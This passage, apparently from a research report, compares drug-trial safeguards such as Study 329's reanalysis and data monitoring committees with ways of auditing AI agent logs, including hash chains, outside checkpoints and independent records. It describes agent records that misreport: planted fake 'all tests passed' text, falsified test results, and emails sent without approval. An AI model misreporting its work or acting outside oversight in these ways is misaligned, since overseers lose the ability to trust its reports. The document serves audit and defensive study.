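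*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the company's data according to the original protocol, which had two primary outcomes. The first was the fall in a depression score that runs from 0 to 52. The average fall was 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6. The protocol had treated a difference of four points as large enough to matter to patients, and chance could easily explain the differences between the groups. The second outcome, the share of patients who responded to treatment, did not differ significantly either.

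The only significant results in the article came from four outcomes that weren't in the protocol. According to the company's internal report, staff had added these outcomes to an analysis plan about two months before anyone learned who had taken which drug. If that is true, nobody could have chosen the outcomes for their results. But Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan and never received it.

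Their figures for the primary outcomes matched those in the company's report, so the efficacy record had integrity in the sense used for logs. The article gave a different impression because it based its conclusion on other measures.

The harms changed more between one document and the next:

| | Journal article, 2001 | Company's report | Reanalysis, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
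| The same, placebo | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All adverse events, paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| All adverse events, placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |

The company's coding dictionary classed most of the suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term that most doctors would read as moodiness. The article also left out any side effect that fewer than 5% of patients had. It grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness as "nervous system" events, and counted 115 on paroxetine and 65 on the placebo. These events were all real, but including the headaches and dizziness reduced the ratio between the two groups from about four to one (61 and 15 events) to less than two to one.

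The reanalysis has weaknesses too. It counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. The company seems not to have done this consistently, so part of the increase reflects a different counting rule. Three of the cases classed as suicidal were borderline. Some of the team had come together because they doubted the original article, although they coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken. GSK said the original article reflects the "honestly-held views" of its authors, which may be true even if a conflict of interest influenced them.

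The article was also sales material. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how a medical communications company drafted it and SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to teenagers, a use the FDA never approved. The authors deny that anyone ghostwrote the article. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawful promotion of the drug for adolescents.

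Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal attached no warning to the Study 329 article until 30 September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and did not rule on the science. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* describes the journal's review as unfinished. In August 2026, Gong, Zeng and colleagues still had to test how much older trials with such problems were affecting the estimates in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*.

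### How well the remedies have worked

Researchers register a trial by entering its plan in a public, time-stamped database, ideally before the first patient joins. In 2004 an international committee of journal editors announced that its members would publish only registered trials, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials and called for a public database of basic results.

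Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement they found, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to much of it anyway. Their list of the 30 newer trials gives registry numbers for 22 of the 24 published trials and none of the six unpublished ones. This fits the idea that a trial is harder to leave unpublished once the public knows it exists, but the evidence is weak because five of the six tested the same drug and some may have started before the rules took effect.

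Enforcement has been poor. By the time of the 2022 paper, the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results uncollected. Registering a trial also achieves little if nobody compares the registry entry with the published article. For one trial, the COMPare team found that two registries and a protocol from the same period each listed different outcomes. On average, the trials COMPare checked correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. This suggests that naming a primary outcome helps more than naming a long list of secondary ones, though even primary outcomes often changed.

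In a stronger version, called Registered Reports, journals review the plan and make a preliminary decision on publication before anyone has results. More than 300 journals offered it by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

With data on individual patients, outsiders can redo the whole analysis, as in Study 329, but such data are rarely available. Of the 409 heavily cited industry trials from 2019 to 2022, 359 had a full protocol that others could read, but only five made their data available. Access can also be slow. GSK let the Study 329 team read about 77,000 pages of case report forms, but only through a remote desktop that one person could effectively use. The team got through the forms of 93 patients and found at least 1,000 pages missing, in no obvious pattern.

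*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* credits those forms with letting the team reclassify harms. The forms revealed extra events, but the team's count of 11 suicidal patients came from the company's report, whose appendices kept the doctors' original wording beside the company's codes. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping the original descriptions next to the codes.

### How a data monitoring committee works

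Registration and open data mostly help after a trial has ended. While it is running, someone has to check whether the drug is hurting people, which requires seeing who is taking it. If the sponsor saw those results, it could stop the trial when the drug happened to look good or switch to a better-looking outcome. Even an honest sponsor could be misled, because testing a useless drug five times during a trial at the 5% level raises the chance of a false success to about 14%, unless the statisticians set a stricter threshold in advance.

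The usual answer is a data monitoring committee, typically three to seven experts, including at least one statistician. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains that the sponsor sets the committee up, but that the committee reviews the data independently and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial. In a typical arrangement:

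1. Before the trial, the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter that covers when the committee will meet and what results would justify stopping.
2. A statistician who is not on the sponsor's trial team matches the incoming data to the list of who is taking what.
3. In an open session, the committee and the sponsor discuss matters such as recruitment, without comparing the treatments.
4. In a closed session, the committee alone looks at deaths, side effects and benefits in each group.
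5. The committee sends the sponsor a recommendation but not the figures behind it.
6. After the last visit, staff lock the database so that nobody can edit it. Only then does the sponsor learn who took what and run the planned analysis, which it can use for both approval and sales.

The same data can therefore serve both oversight and sales, as long as the people monitoring for harm see it first and the sponsor commits to its outcome measures before seeing how the treatment groups compare.

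According to Clinical Leader (2024), the FDA's draft *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) keeps the steering committee, which runs the trial, from seeing results by treatment group and lets it meet the monitoring committee only in open sessions. The draft also recommends that a separate panel decide whether, for example, a chest pain counts as a heart attack, since people who know which drug the patient took might judge differently.

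The law firm King & Spalding highlights the FDA's advice that the committee should weigh safety data against the drug's benefits. A cancer drug that causes ten severe reactions may be worth continuing if it prevents thirty deaths, but a committee that saw only the list of reactions could not know that. Considering benefits can also help the sponsor. FDA Law Blog notes that a committee may let a trial proceed when the sponsor might otherwise have had to end it.

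A sponsor sometimes needs interim information, for example to decide whether to build a factory. At a public meeting, the FDA (2001) advised giving the sponsor only as much as it needs to answer its question. If the sponsor wants to know whether the trial's chance of success is above 60%, it can get a yes or no without seeing the results.

US rules require a data monitoring committee only for emergency studies in which patients can't give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). In other trials, sponsors mostly decide for themselves whether to have one, and they choose its members. The case for these committees also rests more on reasoning than on measured effects, because nobody assigns them to trials at random.

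A committee wouldn't have prevented the misleading article on Study 329, because it has no control over what a company writes after the trial. It also depends on the data it receives, so it might have missed the problem too if its tables had listed suicidal teenagers under "emotional lability".

### What carries over to AI

The easiest trial practice to apply to AI telemetry is controlling when each group sees the data. A reviewer outside the invoice agent's programme team could see wrong payments every week and have the power to stop the agent, while the renewal team would wait until the end of the quarter for a figure whose definition it had agreed beforehand. The practice of keeping the original description of an event also applies. If a clerk writes "paid a fraudster" and the software files it under "exception", an auditor needs to see both.

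A software vendor can't be kept from seeing interim results the way a drug company can, because it needs failure reports immediately to fix its product. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so its maker has little legitimate use for interim results. A software vendor should keep early figures from the staff who sell or defend the product, but in a small company the same people may also fix it.

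Frequent changes also make the result harder to interpret. Suppose the vendor updates the invoice agent every week for twelve weeks and its error rate falls steadily from 3% to 1%. The average is 2%, but the company will be paying for the version with a 1% error rate. One bad update could also cause most of the errors in a quarter, and the average wouldn't reveal it, so a reviewer would need results for each version.

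Many AI deployments have no control group. If the agent makes 200 wrong payments a month, nobody can tell whether it is safer than the clerks it replaced without knowing how many wrong payments the clerks would have made. A control group is easier to set up for invoices than for patients. The company could send a random tenth of its 50,000 monthly invoices to clerks and check both groups against the bank's list. At four minutes per invoice, the clerks' share would take about 333 hours. A control group is harder to set up when staff don't want to give up the tool, as METR found with its programmers.

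The biggest difference between drug trials and pilots of business software is probably that the pilots have no complete file. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because companies had to submit every one to get a drug approved. Most business software needs no such approval. If a vendor runs ten pilots of its agent and three go well, it can publish three case studies, and no regulator has a list of the other seven. A large buyer could ask in the contract for a list of all the pilots, with each one's start date and the reason it ended. The vendor would still compile the list, but the buyer could call some of the customers on it.

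## Can tamper-evident logs remove the problem?

Tamper-evident logging lets a reader detect whether anyone has changed a log since the software wrote it. Vendors advertise it as a reason to trust their records, and it guards against a company altering old entries before an audit or a renewal. But in most of the cases described so far, there is no sign that anyone altered an entry. The company had either never recorded the missing evidence or recorded it but left it out of the figure that buyers saw.

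### How a log can reveal a later change

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short number of fixed length, called its hash or fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

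In a toy version, the invoice agent makes three payments, and the program starts with a fingerprint of 10. For each payment, the program multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the amount and the supplier number, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if supplier 31 becomes 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 to supplier 12 | 7 × 10 + 400 + 12 = 482 | 82 | 82 |
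| $950 to supplier 31 | 7 × 82 + 950 + 31 = 1,555 | 55 | 37 |
| $120 to supplier 8 | 7 × 55 + 120 + 8 = 513 | 13 | 87 |

The second payment went to the wrong supplier, and a month later someone changes 31 to 13 to hide it. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets 37, but the log has 55. If the forger also replaces the 55, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches, so they have to rewrite every later fingerprint too.

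Now suppose nobody edits the log, but the agent paid supplier 31 twice and the program recorded only one of the payments. The log has the same three entries with the same fingerprints, 82, 55 and 13, so every check passes. The checks can't detect the second $950 payment because it was never recorded.

Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite the chain from the altered entry onwards. Digital signatures stop outsiders from doing this, because only the holder of a secret key can sign the entries, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. They don't stop the vendor, which holds the secret key and can sign a rewritten log.

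An outside checkpoint does constrain the vendor. At regular intervals, the vendor records the latest fingerprint somewhere it doesn't control, such as with the buyer, with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain. If the buyer has a note that the third fingerprint was 13 and the vendor's chain now shows 87 in that position, the chain must have changed.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the rest. The software hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, the root, is left. To prove that a payment is among the month's 50,000 entries, the vendor hands over that entry and 16 other fingerprints, about half a kilobyte in all. The auditor recalculates the root from them and compares it with the checkpoint.

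Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods and tested them by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten places. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing those at the last entry because no later fingerprint depended on it. Merkle trees caught those too. Only outside checkpoints exposed a fork, in which a company keeps two internally consistent versions of its log and shows them to different people.

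Entries written since the last checkpoint are still open to tampering. If the invoice agent runs continuously and its vendor lodges a checkpoint every 100 entries, someone has up to about an hour and a half to rewrite an entry and the fingerprints after it.

Few agents have tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports them in only two of the approaches it surveyed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents include such protection when they set up logging.

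### Turning a boast into a checkable claim

An auditor can do little with a claim like "our logs are complete" until someone defines what it covers. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to get the records.

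An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is supported if the evidence covers every relevant action and each one complied. It is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

Zhao applies this to the imagined agent that emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao's checkable version of this claim is that, in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under that policy, before the email goes out, a signed-in person must approve a permission, or grant, that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

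Three systems keep the records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway that every external email has to pass through records the deliveries. The auditor matches them email by email:

| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery of the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. | Met the policy |
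| tx-23 | The agent's log has only a confirmation from its own chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no matching grant. | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway recorded a delivery from the agent's account. The agent's signed log passes its checks but has no such entry, and the server has no matching grant. | Undecidable |

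The claim about March fails because of tx-23 alone. Losing the server's log is a failing in itself, but it doesn't prove that nobody approved tx-31. The fourth email might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message. An auditor with only the agent's log would not have known about the fourth email.

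The checkable claim is narrower than the firm's original one. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a whole batch at once. A vendor could narrow a claim in the same way to make sure it passes the check, so the buyer should have a say in the wording.

### Why an intact log can't prove it is complete

Zhao also proves that integrity checks alone cannot support a claim of this kind. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both with valid grants. Those may be the only emails it sent, or it may have sent a third without a grant and left it out. The log, its signatures and its checkpoints would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else has to give the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

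The proof assumes that the audited company may leave out actions but never invents them, and that the independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them. One violation is enough to contradict a claim, but a sound rule can return "supported" only if every possible violation would have changed at least one independent record.

This is a stricter standard than most audits apply. Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling, which auditors use to reach reasonable confidence at an acceptable cost. If an auditor randomly picks 300 deliveries from the gateway's log and finds all of them in the agent's log, they can be 95% confident that the agent's log is missing fewer than about 1% of the deliveries the gateway recorded. But the sample has to come from the gateway's log, so even this weaker conclusion depends on a second record.

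### The experiment with 28 false records

Zhao illustrates the point with the preprint *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which a log's own hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the system flagged all 28.

Dai and colleagues modified aider, a program that lets a language model edit code. In 14 runs, the modified program left the model's first reply out of its record. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, stating that all the tests had passed. The program calculated a hash chain over its own record, and all 28 chains passed their checks. A separate process logged everything that passed between aider and the model. A script compared the two records in both directions and found every missing reply and every invented paragraph.

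The hash chain was certain to fail, because a fingerprint calculated from a false entry matches that entry. The test was also easy for the outside log to pass, because the researchers knew what they had planted. For later, harder tests, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new records from three coding programs and making altered copies of 66. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text in the 84 originals. It also found real gaps in 15 of the originals, because one of the programs had discarded some of the model's requests to use tools.

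In an earlier test, the comparison used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, and it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these had an innocent explanation, such as a final result that the program never sent back to the model. After the researchers added exemptions for such cases, the comparison flagged only one record. A company that sets up this kind of comparison should expect to spend time distinguishing software quirks from missing evidence.

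Reading records carefully was a poor substitute for having a second record to compare them with. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% of altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered ones. The language model with the fewest false alarms identified 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones.

The source of the second record also mattered. In another test, Dai and colleagues changed failed software tests into passes before either the model or the program's record received the result. The log of the model's traffic therefore contained the same false passes, much as the Chinese air monitors accurately transmitted readings from wet sensors. A record of how each process on the computer had ended exposed all 11 false passes and raised no alarms in 14 control runs.

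Whoever runs the outside log could rewrite it too. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that they matched the log exactly. This check is weaker when one company both sells the agent and runs the model, because the vendor also holds the provider's copies. The buyer would then need a record from its own network or from the systems the agent acts on.

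### Grading independence

"Independent" can mean several things, and an audit may be independent in one sense but not in another. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose three separate grades, each from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | How well the evidence resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
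| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and safeguards | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with outside checkpoints |
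| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that can prove which program wrote them |

If an agent misreads a certain kind of invoice, a second agent built on the same model may well misread it too, so its agreement adds little evidence that the reading is correct. A simple program that compares amounts and account numbers doesn't have that weakness.

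The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it relies on the agent's own model and the agent's account of its actions. Edgeworth's audit of ShotSpotter would score 2 for who controlled the auditor, but at most 1 for evidence, because the vendor supplied the data.

The argument for this weakest-link rule is that someone who wants an undeserved good opinion only has to corrupt one part of the audit. But a grade of 2 for the auditor isn't necessarily as strong as a grade of 2 for the evidence. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an audit graded 1, 3 and 3 catches more faults in the worst case than one graded 2 throughout. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

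Ghanem and Al-Bander also recognise that a record can be genuine but partial. In one collection of web records they discuss, 74 readings had stopped exactly at the software's size limit, so the fingerprints were correct but covered only the first part of each page. They would require every important record to include a declaration of whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the recorder excluded and why. The vendor that logs one run in a hundred would have to declare that sampling rate. That would make the gap visible, although the vendor would still write the declaration.

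In one mathematical model, a typical internal audit of an agent finds and reports an estimated 5.9% of the faults that the agent missed and that left a trace in the logs. The estimate is based on assumed parameters, not observed audits. The modeled audit uses an internal team, a second agent from the same model family, and the provider's logs. The model assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, so the second agent catches about 9.9% of the faults that the first missed. It also assumes that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, which gives about 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the model leaves out any faults that the team's own staff would find. The estimate helps show how little a second agent from the same model family might add, but it would be wrong to quote it as a detection rate.

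### Speed, storage and privacy

Making a log tamper-evident takes little computing time or storage. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built takes about 48 millionths of a second per event and stores 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. For the invoice agent's 50,000 monthly runs, with one event each, that is 2.4 seconds of computing and 26 megabytes a month. At the prices the researchers assume, recording a checkpoint on a blockchain every 100 events would cost about $1.15 a month on a low-cost network or about $3,440 on Ethereum's main network. A buyer willing to hold the checkpoints itself needs no blockchain.

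It takes more resources to make sure that no action goes ahead without a log entry. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The remaining chain is shorter but passes every check. Shaw reproduced this by crashing a database that confirmed entries before saving them to disk. Over five crashes, the database lost seven decisions that the agent's software had already received, and every chain still passed.

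The remedy is to save each log entry before letting the agent act. Shaw tested such a system in 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a frozen server or a full disk. The system returned more than 125,000 decisions, and none was missing from the log. On a laptop, it typically handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer, far more than the invoice agent's one or so a minute.

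The agent has to stop when the log fails, which is a commercial drawback. The product Shaw tested can work this way, but by default it lets the action proceed and records the gap. An engineer might choose that default to keep a hospital's systems running, and a salesperson might like it because an agent looks unreliable when it stops.

Saving the entry first also means the log lists decisions, not completed actions. In Shaw's tests, 3.6% of decisions arrived after the agent's software would have stopped waiting for them. If that software doesn't act when a decision is late, the log will contain approvals for actions that never happened, and a dashboard that counts entries will overstate the agent's work.

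Privacy is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only fingerprints and basic details in the chain, and encrypt the full content separately with a different key for each event, so an auditor investigating three payments gets three keys. The company can erase a batch's content by destroying its key material, and the chain still passes its checks. Whether this erasure satisfies data protection law depends on the country and on what the remaining details reveal. A vendor could also destroy key material to get rid of awkward evidence, and the auditor would know that a record had existed but not what it contained.

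An independent record can create a different privacy problem by duplicating everyone's bank details. In the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues' outside log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in the form they stored it. Zhao suggests that the second system keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For the invoice agent, these might be the payment number, account, amount and time.

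### Actions that no second system sees

Checking the logs will not find an action that bypassed every recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not guarantee that all events reach their recorder, and Shaw assumes that every action goes through the system he tested. A company can make this assumption more plausible by blocking other routes. In the 84 runs, for instance, the coding programs could reach the outside world only through the logging process.

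An auditor can detect some actions that leave no outside trace by comparing other records. Suppose the buyer's mail server received 50,000 invoices in a month, the bank made 47,700 payments for the agent, and clerks received 2,000 doubtful invoices. The agent must have refused or lost the other 300. If the vendor's log has only 180 refusals, 120 invoices are unaccounted for. The auditor would need to match individual invoices, because a duplicate payment would otherwise cancel out a refusal in the totals. Matching them shows which suppliers went unpaid, but not why the agent turned them down.

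### Choices that a hash can't check

With checkpoints held outside the company, cryptography can largely show whether someone has changed an old entry. It can also show when a decision was made. If, in January, the vendor and buyer lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of the formula for hours saved, nobody can change four minutes per invoice to ten in March and credibly claim that it was always ten. A fingerprint of the analysis plan for Study 329 could have shown whether the drug company's staff really added the new outcomes before they knew who had taken which drug.

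But a fingerprint can't show whether four minutes was a fair estimate, or whether the buyer should also have counted corrections. Axon could have put every entry in Draft One's log into a hash chain without keeping any original drafts. ServiceNow's AI steward could change a value formula after previewing the result, and a tamper-evident log would record the change.

People also have to decide what the entries mean. In this example, the invoice agent finished 48,000 runs without a clerk, but 300 of them ended with an unpaid supplier. The renewal team can count four minutes saved for every run, including those 300, and truthfully tell the board that the total comes from a tamper-evident log.

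## How can oversight data be kept apart from value reporting?

A vendor and a buyer can keep oversight apart from value reporting without recording everything twice. They can share one recording of what an agent did and still separate who can change it, who holds it and who publishes figures from it. Each separation has drawbacks, and there are good reasons to start from a single stream of data.

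### The case for a single stream

A single log needs only one format, one set of access rules and one team to repair it. This mostly saves staff time, because someone would have to maintain a second system and explain why its totals differ from the first. It saves little storage, since a log like the invoice agent's takes up very little space.

A shared log also lets both readers argue from the same facts. If the renewal team says 48,000 invoices went through, and the risk reviewer says 300 of them left a supplier unpaid, they can open the same 300 entries. With two systems, they may never settle which one is right.

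Sales also pay for logging that might not otherwise exist. A manager who gets a monthly savings figure from a log has a reason to keep funding it, whereas a log that only investigators use is easy to cut after a year with few incidents. Commercial use can expose faults too, as it did with the gap in Copilot's audit log. But a team working on contract renewals will notice missing successes much sooner than missing failures, so it can't be relied on to catch gaps in the record of failures.

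These are good arguments for recording each event once. They are much weaker as arguments for letting the same people choose the fields, hold the entries and calculate the savings. Vendors and buyers can divide those jobs in several ways:

| Design | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the oversight record first and calculate value from a copy | Sales staff thin out or edit the record to suit a figure | A second database and a short delay | Airlines send regulators totals and keep the details separately, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI logs |
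| Buyer or third party holds the record | The vendor loses, edits or deletes entries | Storage, security and staff | Reported pollution jumped when Chinese cities could no longer edit their readings |
| Staff rewarded for adoption can't change log settings | Someone drops an awkward field or shortens retention | Slower changes | Mostly reasoning |
| Vendor and buyer fix the metric in advance and publish failures beside it | Someone picks the formula after seeing the result | Time to agree, and awkward restatements | Drug trials, where undeclared changes remained common despite registration |
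| Someone other than the vendor appoints and pays the auditor | The auditor goes easy on a client | Fees, and a body to run the scheme | The Gujarat experiment, which changed several things at once |
| Law or contract limits reuse | People stop making honest entries because others will use them for something else | Legal work, and some useful analysis lost | Decades of use in US aviation, without a controlled comparison |

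### Write the record first, then count from a copy

For the invoice agent, this design would work as follows:

1. The agent's software writes a full entry for each run, with the supplier, the bank account and the grounds for paying.
2. Overnight, a program copies a few fields into a separate database: the run's identifier, the date, the agent's version and the outcome.
3. The programme team calculates hours saved from the copy. Its accounts can't write to the original.
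4. If a clerk reverses a payment three weeks later, the program corrects the outcome in the copy, and the savings for that month fall.

The last step is easy to forget, but without it the copy would still count failures as successes. The copy also has to keep the run's identifier, so that anyone who doubts the figure can trace it back to individual invoices.

This arrangement mostly solves the sampling problem. The renewal team can work from one run in a hundred without limiting what the risk reviewer can look up. The buyer can also control the timing, as data monitoring committees do in drug trials, by letting the reviewer see results before the renewal team. But a copy can't include events that the software never recorded, and the vendor may still have designed the original entries with a sales chart in mind.

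### Who holds the record

If the vendor keeps the only log, the buyer depends on the vendor's competence as well as its honesty. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on outside developers at FAST Enterprises to answer requests for data from its own software. When the state's auditor general asked for records, the agency couldn't supply credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits.

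A buyer can avoid this by having the agent send each entry, as soon as it is written, to storage that the buyer controls. The vendor's account could add entries and read them, since its engineers need them to fix faults, but could not alter or delete them. The buyer then has to protect a store full of suppliers' bank details, which a small company may do less well than the vendor would. The buyer also has to prevent its own AI programme team from controlling the store.

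*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who designed twelve African AI evaluation projects and who controlled their computers, data, funding and access to models. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control those resources had partial independence at most. This result follows partly from the definitions, because the paper counts the ability to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence. It is still a useful warning for a buyer that can ask any question about an agent but has to ask the vendor to run the search.

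A third party can hold the log instead, but if the vendor chooses and pays that custodian, the custodian has a reason to please the vendor. US aviation found a custodian with much less at stake.

### How aviation protects safety reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, can fine pilots or suspend their certificates, so they have a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. In April 1975 it began inviting pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report hazards. Less than four months later it signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that this would protect everyone's anonymity and so bring in more information. NASA runs the system, which the FAA still funds.

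Suppose a pilot descends below the altitude that a controller assigned. The report goes through these steps:

1. The pilot describes the event on a form, which has a separate strip for name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still on them.
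3. For any other report, they can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. They then stamp it with the time and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. They delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. NASA looks for patterns and publishes what it finds. If a hazard is urgent, it alerts the FAA as soon as the identifying details are gone.

The receipt can protect the pilot from a fine or suspension. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it will not impose either penalty if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can't use the report itself in an enforcement case unless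 the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

A second programme, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), covers data that aircraft record automatically. Airlines analyse data from routine flights for warning signs such as unusually fast descents. AVweb's *FOQA* says such programmes were held back because airlines and pilots feared that the data would end up in enforcement cases, public records requests and lawsuits. The FAA began a trial programme in 1995. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part unless a regulation barred the agency from using the data to punish them.

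The 2001 rule gave them that protection, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, an airline must get the FAA's approval for a plan that describes what data it will collect and how it will correct problems. Only the airline sees the data from individual flights. The FAA gets statistics, such as the average maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet for each type of aircraft at each airport, and a report of each corrective action. If an airline ignores a safety problem in the data, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and data collected after that is not protected. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also prevents public disclosure of what the agency receives.

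The FAA expected that a single recorder might eventually serve both the compulsory flight record and the voluntary programme, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). Data from the compulsory recorder counts as FOQA data only if the approved plan includes it. Aviation therefore relies on rules about how data is used, and doesn't need separate hardware.

Aviation is only a partial precedent for AI telemetry, because it separated learning from punishment rather than from sales. Its most useful part is probably the protection it gives people who admit mistakes. A clerk who approved a bad payment should be able to report it to someone outside the AI programme without being penalised for the report. Clerks would then have less reason to hide corrections. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), similarly says that pressure to open up to outsiders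 can discourage companies from examining themselves rigorously.

Confidential reporting is harder to justify for AI vendors than in aviation. Many vendors would welcome a rule that kept failures confidential and barred anyone from using them against the company. In aviation, other reporting duties still apply and a crash is hard to hide, whereas a wrongly refused invoice can easily go unnoticed. Suppliers also need to see the entries about their own cases. Voluntary reports can't show how often something goes wrong, because their number depends on who chooses to file.

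### Who can change the settings

A well-protected log is of little use if someone can switch off many of its fields. One safeguard is to stop anyone whose bonus, budget or sales target depends on adoption from changing what the agent records, how much it samples or how long it keeps entries. Buyers have to arrange this separation deliberately. In ServiceNow, for example, a person with the "AI steward" role can both approve an agent and edit the formula that calculates its value.

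The rule could let engineers add a field whenever they like but require the risk reviewer's consent to remove one, lower the sampling rate or shorten retention. The system would record who made each change and why. Most weekly updates to the agent would then go ahead without delay, and anyone later investigating whether a gap was deliberate would have the written reasons, which are usually missing.

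In a small firm, the engineer who maintains the log may also own shares or handle the renewal. A second signature from the buyer would then be a reasonable substitute for separating the two roles. This safeguard takes little effort, but the case for it rests on the general logic of separating duties. No one seems to have measured how often sales staff change log settings or how much the rule would help.

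### Fix the figure before anyone sees it

The vendor and buyer can write down what "hours saved" means before the month begins. The definition would name the events, the minutes credited to each, where that estimate came from and what to subtract, and it would have a version number.

Suppose version 1 credits the invoice agent with four minutes for each of its 48,000 runs without a clerk, or 3,200 hours. The buyer later adopts version 2, which leaves out the 300 runs that ended with an unpaid supplier and subtracts 15 minutes for each of the clerks' 1,200 corrections. The new total is 2,880 hours. The report should show both totals for the earlier month, so that nobody mistakes the change of method for a decline in the agent's work.

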